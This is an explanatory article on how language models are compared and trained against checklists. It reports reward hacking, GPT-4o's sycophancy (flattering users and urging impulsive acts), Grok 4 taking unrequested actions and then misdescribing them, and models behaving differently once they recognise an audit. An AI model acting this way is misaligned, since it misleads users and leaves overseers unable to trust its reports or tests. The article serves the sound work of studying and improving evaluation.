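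Those models had a rule to follow. Pan and colleagues also tested what happens without one, giving OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never picked a winner. When the instructions left the trade-offs open, it picked one in 176 of the 400 presentations, although its own criterion scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 cases (29.8% of the 400), it didn't state the premise that settled the conflict. The instructions allowed it to explain its choice or to call the pair underdetermined.

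GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 5% of presentations where the criteria split one against one, and in 96% where they split four against one. Counting criteria treats them all as equally important. Many people would still accept a four-to-one majority as a good reason to pick a winner, but a judge that relies on counting should include that in its answer.

The 29.8% may not apply to more realistic answers, because TradeoffBench uses artificial tasks. On answers from MultiPref, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 36 conflicts and stated its premise in 29 of them. Even with an explicit rule against picking a winner when the criteria conflict, it picked one in 16 of 45 presentations where four human raters agreed that there was a conflict. This was a different problem, because GPT-6.1-sol had followed the rule but its own scores showed one answer dominating.

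### What declared weights add on HUMAINE

HUMAINE's human scores let researchers test declared weights without a model judge. Dominance alone settles 78.0% of the comparisons. Pan and colleagues then required every criterion to carry between 20% and 40% of the total weight, as in the example above. This also settles conflicts of three criteria against one, which raises the share to 80.5%.

The added decisions matched participants' overall choices less often. Exactly equal weights would settle still more comparisons, including those where one model wins two criteria, loses one and ties on the other. The paper's counts give the rate of disagreement for each kind of split:

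| How the criteria split | Comparisons | With an overall winner | Participant chose the model that won fewer criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model dominates | 23,732 | 22,437 | 196 (0.9%) |
| Three against one | 756 | 723 | 28 (3.9%) |
| Two against one, with one tie | 2,222 | 2,002 | 263 (13.1%) |

The declared range adds little because three-against-one conflicts are rare. Equal weights add much more. They match 87% of the overall choices even when the criteria split two against one, though a halo effect may have inflated that figure.

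The 20–40% range also treats all four criteria alike, but participants may not have. Pan and colleagues tried a second range that let trust count for up to 55%. This range gives no winner in the 238 three-against-one conflicts where trust alone opposes the other three criteria. In those conflicts, participants went against the majority of criteria in 14 of 225 overall choices (6.2%), compared with 14 of 498 (2.8%) in the other three-against-one conflicts. Some people apparently give trust extra weight, but 14 cases in each group is limited evidence.

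If nobody can state a range of weights, testers can infer one from past choices. Pan and colleagues looked at how each of 80 MultiPref raters had resolved up to four conflicts, and allowed only weights that would produce the same choices. This decided 110 more comparisons out of 4,847. The rater had an overall preference in 106 of those, and the inferred weights picked a different winner in 16 (15.1%). For two raters, no set of weights could reproduce even these few choices.

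### Equal weights, vetoes and priority orders

When all the criteria on a list have equal weight, a group of criteria counts for more if it is divided into more items. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools for long financial tasks, gives nine metrics equal weight. A model judge scores six of them and fixed algorithms score the other three, so the judge's scores carry two thirds of the weight. Splitting the weight evenly between the two groups only made two models in the middle of the 13-model ranking swap places.

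Other rankings are less stable. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which ranks models by how much their writing style changes with the prompt, found that the same four models ranked highest under every combined score it tried, but the order of the first three depended on the weights. Testers can check a ranking's stability by recalculating it with other weights. For a claim about two models, they should check whether those two ever swap places, because models with close scores can change order even when the ranking is stable overall.

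A *veto* makes an answer lose if it fails a critical criterion, however well it does on the rest. This would fix the earlier amoxicillin checklist, on which a dangerous answer and a correct one both scored 40%. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), which scores models for finance work from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, adds a similar requirement to its total score. Without it, a model with 0 on one dimension and 5 on the other six would average 4.3 under equal weights.

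Vetoes make the result depend heavily on one score. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers as dangerous, one good answer in twenty loses outright. The tester also needs another rule for when both answers pass or both fail. For whole models, the veto has to set a maximum rate, such as one dangerous answer in a thousand, because almost any model will fail at least once in a long enough test.

With a strict *priority order*, the tester compares the models on the most important criterion first and looks at the next only if there is a tie. This suits pass-or-fail criteria. With finer scores, exact ties are rare, so a model with 90.1% accuracy would beat one with 90.0% even if the winner's answers were barely readable.

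Treating small gaps as ties can produce a circular ranking. Suppose Models A, B and C have accuracies of 90%, 91% and 92%, the tester ignores gaps below two points, and A is the warmest and C the least warm. A beats B and B beats C on warmth, but C beats A on accuracy.

A looser order ranks the criteria by importance but still lets several minor ones outweigh a major one. For TradeoffBench, Pan and colleagues tried requiring that correctness count at least as much as completeness, and completeness at least as much as each of the rest. This settled only 496 of the 1,345 conflicts. It can't settle a conflict between an answer that wins only on correctness and one that wins only on format, for example, because the two criteria could have equal weight. Yet when asked which answer was better overall, each of the six open-weight models picked a winner in at least 96% of the 849 unsettled conflicts.

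Voting rules can also produce a winner. In *Multi-Criteria Model Comparison for Large Language Models*, Harman and Scheuerman treat each criterion as a voter. A model wins if it beats every other model on a majority of criteria. If no model does, each model gets points for its rank on each criterion, and the most important criterion can break any remaining tie.

Ranking by points is a seriously flawed way to compare two models, because the result can depend on which other models are included. Suppose Model A beats Model B on two of three criteria. Two more models then join the comparison, ranking below both on those two criteria but between them on the third. With 4 points for first place down to 1 for last, A gets 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and B gets 3 + 3 + 4 = 10, so B now wins. Harman and Scheuerman saw some models change order when they narrowed their comparison from 67 models to 25 smaller ones,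 partly because of how the scoring treated missing results.

### A rating for each dimension

Testers can avoid weighting the criteria by reporting each one separately. Wu and Aji proposed this in *Style Over Substance* (2023) and called it Multi-Elo. Elo ratings come from chess and, like the Bradley-Terry model, use wins and losses to estimate strength. A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

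Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write several versions of answers to 40 questions, some of them deliberately flawed. They then used GPT-4 to compare the versions, first overall and then separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language. Two of the versions show why the separate ratings are useful:

| GPT-4's rating | Correct, about 50 words | About three minor factual errors, about 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1096 | 1206 |
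| Accuracy | 1158 | 993 |
| Helpfulness | 1009 | 1248 |
| Language | 1199 | 1200 |

The flawed version has the higher overall rating, although GPT-4 rated it as less accurate. The first row alone would mislead a reader who cares most about accuracy. Separate ratings didn't help in the same way with crowd workers, who rated the longer, flawed version higher even on accuracy (1036 against 963). These results are from 2023, and current judges may do better.

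HUMAINE also ranks its 28 models on each criterion. Petrova and colleagues report that Grok-3 came second on task performance but eighth on both communication style and fluidity. Magistral Medium came second on fluidity, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust. Someone who wants help with a difficult task could reasonably choose Grok-3, while someone who wants pleasant conversation could reasonably choose Magistral Medium. Anyone who wants both qualities has to decide how much each matters.

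### Whether to name a winner

The main argument for always naming a winner is that users have to choose a model. If the tester doesn't name one, they may choose by price, habit or advertising, and the test will have been of little use. HUMAINE's participants rarely called the overall result a tie, so people can evidently make most such choices.

Leaving out the prompts where the criteria conflict can also mislead readers. Suppose that over 1,000 prompts, Model A dominates on 100, Model B dominates on 50, and the criteria conflict or tie on the other 850. It is true that Model A won 67% of the decided comparisons, but those comparisons cover only 15% of the prompts. A tester who withholds verdicts should always report how many prompts were left undecided.

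The argument for withholding a winner is that naming one replaces the buyer's priorities with the tester's. Some MultiPref raters gave identical scores and still preferred different answers, so no single set of weights suits everyone. Withholding a winner also flags comparisons that are worth a closer look. On HUMAINE, two-against-one splits make up 8.3% of the comparisons that equal weights would decide, but 54% of the cases where equal weights disagree with the participant.

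The case for withholding is strongest when the tester would otherwise hide the weights. A tester who publishes them can name a winner, but it is often more useful to report the weight at which the winner changes. Suppose Model A scores 9 for accuracy and 5 for warmth, and Model B scores 7 and 8. If accuracy has weight *a* and warmth has the rest, then

A's score − B's score = 2*a* − 3(1 − *a*) = 5*a* − 3

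The difference is positive when *a* is above 0.6. The tester can therefore report that, on these scales, Model A is better for anyone who gives accuracy more than 60% of the weight, and Model B for anyone who gives it less. A pharmacist and a bereavement counsellor can both use that result, though they will probably choose different models.

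## Training a model on an incomplete checklist

The pharmacist and the counsellor are choosing between finished models, and a checklist with a gap may still lead them to the right one. Developers also use checklists to train models, and the same gap can do much more harm during training.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores each one against the checklist, and a program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the score the *reward*.

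General ability can hide a gap in a checklist when models are compared. Among models that haven't trained on a medical checklist, those that mention more of the listed facts usually know more medicine and make fewer mistakes, even if the checklist doesn't cover mistakes.

Training a model on a checklist can raise its score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, the model can earn points by mentioning more facts, whether or not it knows more, and each extra sentence is another chance to be wrong. Before comparing two models on a checklist, a tester should therefore find out whether either trained on that checklist or a similar one.

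### What happens to an omitted attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this problem mathematically. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the machine works to raise a *proxy*, a score that depends on only some of them. They assume that:

- More of any attribute is better for the person, all else equal.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so once the resources run out, raising one means lowering another.
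- The proxy goes up with every attribute it names, and nobody changes it along the way.
- The machine keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.

If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could raise the proxy further by moving a little from that attribute to a named one, so the state would not be final.

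Suppose there are 12 units to divide among three attributes, and the value of the result is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. The proxy adds up only the first two square roots.

| Units for each attribute | Proxy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The even split has the highest possible value, 6. If the machine starts there, it raises the proxy from 4 to 4.90 and lowers the value from 6 to 4.90. If it starts from the first row, it raises the value before lowering it, but someone watching only the proxy would see steady improvement.

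The final state can still be good under the theorem. If the third square root counted for only a tenth as much, the machine would still reach 4.90, and the best possible value would be 4.91. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the value can end up arbitrarily low only if the omitted attribute can fall far enough and pushing any attribute ever higher eventually becomes impossible or not worth the loss in the others. In the example, the loss is limited because the third attribute can't go below zero.

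They also analyse two remedies. The machine could leave the omitted attributes as they are, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows what they are. Or the person could keep replacing the proxy with one made of the attributes that matter most at the time. In the first row, another unit of either of the first two attributes adds about 0.41 to the value and another unit of the third adds only 0.15, so a proxy made of the first two is a good choice. At the even split, another unit of any of the three adds the same amount, so it is time to stop. Replacing the proxy works only if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to keep up.

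### How far the theorem applies to language models

Several of these assumptions fail for language models. Qualities don't always compete. For example, correcting a wrong dose makes an answer more accurate without making it less clear. More of a quality isn't always better, since an answer can be too warm. Training also stops after a limited number of steps, and developers often penalize the model for moving too far from the original. The theorem is therefore most useful as a warning about qualities that do compete with the listed ones. Concision is the obvious example, because including every required fact makes an answer longer.

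Naming every quality wouldn't remove the danger. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include everything people care about but trade the attributes off differently than people do. Suppose the proxy in the example adds up the units of all three attributes but counts those of the first double. It is highest when the first attribute gets all 12 units, which gives a value of √12 = 3.46, lower than the 4.90 from leaving an attribute out.

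If the possible outcomes are bounded, a proxy of this kind can reduce the value to that of the worst *efficient* outcome. An outcome is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. Whether this is a disaster depends on which outcomes are possible. In the paper's example, an agent running a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it could still end up serving as many meals as possible with no regard for satisfaction.

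Another of the paper's theorems shows that a proxy can match human values closely on all but a tiny share of cases and still give its highest score to the worst case. In the completeness tests described earlier, a checklist could therefore agree with overall verdicts on 99% of sampled answers and still reward very bad answers in training, if training finds the other 1%. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist. They call the one they construct not particularly natural, and they don't estimate how often training would produce such a proxy.

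### Scale AI's experiments

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which Scale AI researchers published in May 2026, describes experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They trained it on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own checklist. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 assessed the results but took no part in the training. On the model's answers before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the stronger judge agreed on 92% of both.

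This design distinguishes scoring errors from flaws in the checklist. If the training judge and the panel apply the same checklist to the same answers and disagree, the likely cause is a scoring error. If the panel prefers one model when using the checklist and the other when judging without it, the checklist is probably flawed.

To measure scoring errors, the researchers checked every 25 training steps what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Versions of the model with two and four times as many parameters behaved much the same with the weak judge, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest version.

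The errors fell into three groups of similar size. Judges gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion (36%), when it implied what it should have stated (35%), and when it said something related but different (29%). The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

The model improved less with the weak judge on HealthBench, which the researchers used as an outside check. The untrained model scored 0.214. With the weak judge it reached 0.293 after 200 steps and then fell to 0.277, while with the stronger judge it finished at 0.316.

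The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training without an outside judge. They let the model write answers with the checklist in view, then calculated how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. In every run, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's checklist score. Because the method treats the checklist as the target, it can't reveal anything the checklist leaves out.

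### When a better judge isn't enough

The stronger judge removed most of the scoring errors, but the trained model still got worse in ways the checklist didn't measure. In the medical run with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. The trained model won with the checklist and lost without it on 304 (70%) of the 432 prompts where neither method produced a tie.

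The panel's ratings without the checklist show where the model lost ground. They run from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness improved and everything else declined, concision most of all. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The drop in concision is roughly what the theorem would predict for a quality that competes with those on the checklist, although concision was still well above the bottom of the scale when training stopped.

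The researchers suspect that the checklists were lopsided. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what each one requires. Criteria for content an answer must include, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for what an answer must not contain, including false statements, carried 8.6%. Someone writing a checklist can list the facts a good answer needs but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

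During training, the share of required content that the model supplied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success at avoiding forbidden content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. With the weights above, the gain adds about 13.4 points of reward and the drop subtracts about 0.2. Even if the model had failed every criterion about forbidden content by the end, it would have lost only about 4.4 points.

HealthBench's physician-written checklists are less lopsided, with 22.5% of their weight on forbidden content. When the panel compared the same two models using these checklists, only 33% of prompts had the trained model winning with the checklist but losing without it. The questions also differed, so the balance of the checklists may not fully explain the lower figure.

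There are good reasons for caution about these results. All the judges were models. Their scores on individual criteria matched human experts' about as well as two experts would be expected to match each other, but the researchers didn't check the panel's overall preferences in this way. When the panel judged without the checklist, the researchers still told it to rate accuracy and concision, among other things, and to count false claims. In effect, it was using a shorter and more general checklist, and patients might have liked the long answers better. The researchers trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much chance affected the training. They also acknowledge that the link between lopsided lists and bloated answers is a correlation.

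*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) fills some of these gaps by using a different small model, Qwen3-4B, and three training runs per method. Two judges with no checklist compared the medical answers. One preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In science, one judge almost always preferred the untrained model and the other almost never did. In creative writing, both nearly always preferred the trained one. The reversal therefore looks real in medicine, but training on checklists doesn't always cause it.

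### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random part of the checklist at each training step, so that no single shortcut was rewarded every time. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score answers to separate test questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half the criteria raised the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science.

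The method can fail when criteria nearly duplicate each other. If a checklist repeats a requirement in three criteria and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which further improved the stronger judge's score.

This remedy addresses only scoring errors. It adds no criteria, so the model still gets no reward for qualities the checklist omits. Both judges used checklists, so the experiment couldn't have detected an improvement in anything unlisted. Even for scoring errors, the benefit is mostly a slower decline. In science, the model trained on the full checklist peaked at 67.5, well above the 57.4 that the dropout model averaged late in training. A developer who can afford regular checks by a stronger judge may do better to stop training at the peak, although Claude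 Sonnet 4.6 costs at least twenty times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

### Grouping the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes Scale AI's explanation and blames adding up points. Its researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as rewording an answer changed it. Any developer can run this test before training, and it would have given clear warning here.

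The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a *failure clause*, which cancels the group's points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

The earlier amoxicillin checklist shows why both parts matter. Suppose one group, worth 23 points, contains the instruction not to take the drug, the explanation and the ban on recommending a dose, and another, worth 10, contains the advice about the dentist and emergency signs. The dangerous answer, which told the patient to take the drug but gave good advice about the dentist and emergencies, still earns 10 of 33 points. It scores zero only if a clause cancels the second group's points when the answer recommends the drug.

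The researchers scored the models on HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. The untrained model scored 54.1, the model trained on added-up points 26.0, and the ProRubric model 36.8. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them gave 34.9. Halving the maximum length gave 27.1, and changing the weights gave 25.3. So the way the points combine matters, much as Cross and colleagues' theory suggests, and length alone doesn't explain the drop in scores.

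Still, ProRubric recovered only 38% of the loss. One of the physicians' criteria is that an urgent referral not be buried in a long answer, but the training checklists had no rule against that. This explanation seems compatible with Scale AI's, and each seems to account for part of the loss. Grouping corrects bad trade-offs between listed qualities, but only the failure clauses can add something the list left out, and removing them lowered the score by 2.3 points.

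### Checking every sentence, or adding criteria during training

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, compare several remedies on the same medical prompts. Their own, called FORK, combines two numbers. *Recall* is the usual checklist score, the share of the wanted content that an answer contains. *Precision* is the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. The simplest version of the reward is

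reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with 60% recall and 80% precision gets a reward of 0.69. If padding raises recall to 70% but lowers precision to 35%, the reward falls to 0.47.

They also tested OnlineRubrics, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed in 2025. At every training step, a language model compares the current model's answers with those of another version, here the untrained model, and writes new criteria based on the differences. The win rates below are against the untrained model. GPT-5.4 judged the answers using Scale AI's instructions for comparisons without a checklist.

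| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary checklist | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on forbidden content | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

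Giving more weight to forbidden content barely helped, so changing the weights alone can't fix the imbalance that Scale AI found. Adding two criteria, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct, helped even less, probably because each is all or nothing. Once an answer contains one false claim, more false claims don't lower its score further, whereas FORK lowers the score for each one.

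FORK addresses a missing dimension because it penalises errors that nobody thought to list. Its win rate is probably somewhat inflated, since the judge's instructions stress accuracy and concision, which FORK trains for. It still won 84.8% of the time when the judge was given different instructions. Training with a reward based on a judge's overall preference produced almost as high a win rate, but the answers covered less of the required content.

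OnlineRubrics addresses missing dimensions most directly and comes closest to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's idea of replacing the proxy as things change. But in this test, the model trained with it still lost about nine comparisons in ten. It met 36.9% of the criteria about forbidden content, compared with 40.4% for the untrained model, so the new criteria don't seem to have limited the padding. These figures come from a rival team's version of the method, and a different comparison model might produce better criteria.

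FORK decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to the checklist, so if the list leaves out grapefruit juice, as in the earlier example, a correct warning about it counts as unnecessary and lowers the reward. OnlineRubrics could add the missing criterion, but only if one of the two answers it compares mentions grapefruit juice or the model writing the criteria happens to produce it without that cue.

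## Searching for dimensions the comparison missed

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes four kinds of check that OpenAI ran before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Offline evaluations scored the model on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. Experts at the company tried the model by hand. An A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of users, tracked ratings, preferences and usage.

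The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

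No deployment check tracked *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own good. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, but nobody had told the expert testers to look for it, and some of them worried more about tone and style. The A/B test couldn't catch it either, because people who enjoy flattery give it good ratings.

OpenAI had also tested each of the update's changes separately, and each looked beneficial. The changes included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The company's early assessment was that together they may have increased sycophancy by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept it in check. One of the changes added a reward for thumbs-up ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

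Testing each change separately can miss a new difference even if the changes don't interact. Suppose people object to flattery only above 5 on some scale, the old model is at 1, and each of three changes adds 2. Any one change brings the model to 3, which nobody minds, but all three bring it to 7. The tester therefore has to search for new differences in the finished model.

### OpenAI's remedies and the next failure

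OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch on qualitative evidence alone, even when A/B tests look good. It planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers and promised to publish known limitations with each update. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised evaluations that would help find other problems.

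A sycophancy test catches sycophancy, but the next failure will probably be something else, and OpenAI concedes that its evaluations won't catch everything. Giving more weight to hands-on testing is a better answer, because testers can report that something is off without being able to name it. But a company that held back every release somebody felt uneasy about would release very little, so it needs a way to turn that unease into a specific claim it can test.

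The next unlisted failure was less serious. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The company didn't find this alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common.

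ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, and the habit had spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, and employees noticed the goblin mentions as soon as they tried the model.

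OpenAI says the investigation gave it new tools for auditing behaviour. The tools are progress, but users and employees noticed the problem before the tools helped explain it.

### Letting people use the models freely

In free-form testing, the tester gives both models, with their names hidden, to people who know the work and lets them work as they normally would. Before seeing any checklist, each person writes down how the models differ and keeps an example of each difference. The tester then merges the notes into a list of candidate differences, such as "Model A agrees with the user's mistakes".

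People can produce useful lists this way. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses an earlier study as a yardstick. In that study, 200 people each read 100 to 200 questions with answers from humans and from ChatGPT, and together they identified ten differences. Some concerned style, such as ChatGPT's formal tone, but the readers also noticed that it could make up facts and that it answered the literal question where people picked up hidden meanings.

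Open-ended testing can find faults that emerge only over a long conversation, provided the testers have long conversations. It tends to miss rare faults and slow changes. For example, a mention of a goblin can seem charming in a single conversation, so a tester may not notice that the model is mentioning goblins more and more often. Experts are also susceptible to flattery, and several from the same office may overlook the same things. It helps to include some outsiders and to ask testers to argue with the model or bring it a bad plan.

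### Describing the differences between two sets of answers

A program can read far more answers than a panel of experts. Dunlap and colleagues built VibeCheck to find what they call vibes, meaning dimensions of tone, style or content that people can perceive. It works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o reads 20 random prompts with both models' answers, five at a time, and proposes dimensions on which the answers differ, such as formal to friendly.
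2. Two cheaper models judge which answer is higher on each dimension, using other prompts. They see each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.
3. The program drops dimensions on which the judges hardly agree or the models hardly differ.
4. One statistical formula uses the remaining dimensions to predict which model wrote which answer. Another predicts which answer the user preferred.
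5. The program returns to the pairs where the first formula guessed wrong, and GPT-4o looks for new dimensions there.

Dunlap and colleagues tried VibeCheck on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama was about as popular as the other two, although they beat it on standard tests. The researchers found that Llama joked more, used more formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics, and that voters tended to like all of this. On pairs not used for fitting, VibeCheck identified which model wrote which answer 80% of the time and predicted which answer voters preferred 61% of the time.

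The second figure is less impressive than the first, because a ready-made list of ten dimensions, which GPT-4o wrote without seeing the answers, also picked the preferred answer 61% of the time. That list identified the model only 72% of the time. In this case the search found more ways to tell the models apart, but it didn't explain the votes any better.

The method did better on a case that resembles the tied pairs discussed earlier. Dunlap and colleagues took mathematics problems that both GPT-4o and Llama 405B had solved, so the two tied on correctness. Model judges still preferred GPT-4o's solutions 76% of the time. VibeCheck found that Llama explained its steps in too much detail and GPT-4o used more mathematical notation, and the dimensions it found predicted 73% of the preferences. (GPT-4o was one of the two judges, and such judges tend to favour their own work.)

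When Dunlap and colleagues ran VibeCheck on the answers that the 200 people had read, it recovered most of the human list but missed the invented facts and the literal reading of questions. They suspect this is because GPT-4o, which proposes the dimensions, has the same weaknesses. A tester should therefore also have a model from another company propose dimensions, and should not rely on either model to notice false statements. Separate runs can give different lists, so it is worth combining several.

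*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns a set of past choices into written principles. It has AI judges evaluate these principles, which a tester can also read for signs of bias. This can reveal a reason for the choices that nobody put on the checklist, but not a fault that the people choosing didn't notice or didn't mind.

### Planted differences

Nobody knows the full list of differences between two real models, so researchers test the tools on models in which they have planted one. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two tools this way. Both looked for differences in answers to 1,000 prompts from real chats, and a judge model then checked each suggestion on 500 new prompts. Two numbers describe how a suggestion fared:

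frequency = prompts where the behaviour is stronger in one model / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where it is stronger in the predicted model / prompts where it is stronger in either

One model had learned to give risky financial advice, and both tools found that it gave harmful advice. The difference appeared on only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%), but it went in the predicted direction on all 17 (100% accuracy). If the two models were equally prone to this, the chance of all 17 going that way would be 1 in 131,072. So a rare difference can be well established, even though an average over all 500 prompts would have nearly hidden this one.

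Neither tool found the second planted behaviour, a tendency to assume that the user is a woman. They reported side effects of the training instead, such as shorter answers. Kempf and colleagues later discovered that the model had never expressed this assumption in its answers to their prompts, few of which gave it an opportunity to. A tool that reads only those answers therefore could not have found it.

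The tools also differ in how useful their descriptions are. One asks a language model to describe each pair of answers and groups similar descriptions. The other has a model read the answers and uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that splits the model's internal activity into features that people can often name. When Google revised Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the first tool reported more use of tables, while the second reported more of the pipe and hyphen characters used to make them. A count confirmed that tables had become more common, appearing in 0.7% of the old version's answers and 13.9% of the new version's.

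Researchers disagree about which approach finds more. *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders find bigger differences than a language model does. Kempf and colleagues improved the language-model method and found the two about equally accurate. A tester without special equipment can reasonably start with a language model.

For models whose internals are open, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another method, which gives both models the same text, subtracts one model's internal activity from the other's, and uses a third model to put the difference into words. This could in principle expose a model's unstated assumptions. With closed models, testers see only the answers, so they have to choose prompts that might reveal hidden habits.

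### Automated auditors

An auditor is a model that probes another model in conversation, so it can create situations where behaviors the comparison missed may show up. Anthropic released an open-source auditor called Petri in October 2025, and its first run on 14 models found deception and whistleblowing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

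An audit starts from a paragraph describing a situation, such as a user in a manic episode who wants encouragement. The auditor invents the user, writes a system prompt, simulates any tools and talks to the target model for up to 30 turns. If the target resists, the auditor can go back and try another approach. A judge model then scores the conversation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists over 170 situations and 38 scoring dimensions, including unprompted sycophancy.

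In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors put each model through 181 situations. Grok 4 stood out because it took actions nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when asked. A test that scored single answers for honesty could easily miss that combination.

Petri can explore a wide range of situations, but it gives every conversation the same 38 scores. A new kind of difference may appear in a conversation without changing any of them, and a habit like the goblins probably wouldn't raise any. Someone still has to read a sample of the conversations or run a comparison tool on them.

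The models may also recognise that they are being audited. Anthropic rewrote the situations and added a filter that rejects unrealistic messages from the auditor. Together, these changes cut signs of test awareness by a median of 47.3% on Claude models. Several models then took fewer unrequested actions, apparently because the temptations were less conspicuous and some models missed them, not because the models were better behaved.

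Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that runs the target model with its real system prompt inside the software customers use, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, as Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, it handed the project to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that outsiders would trust the results, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026).

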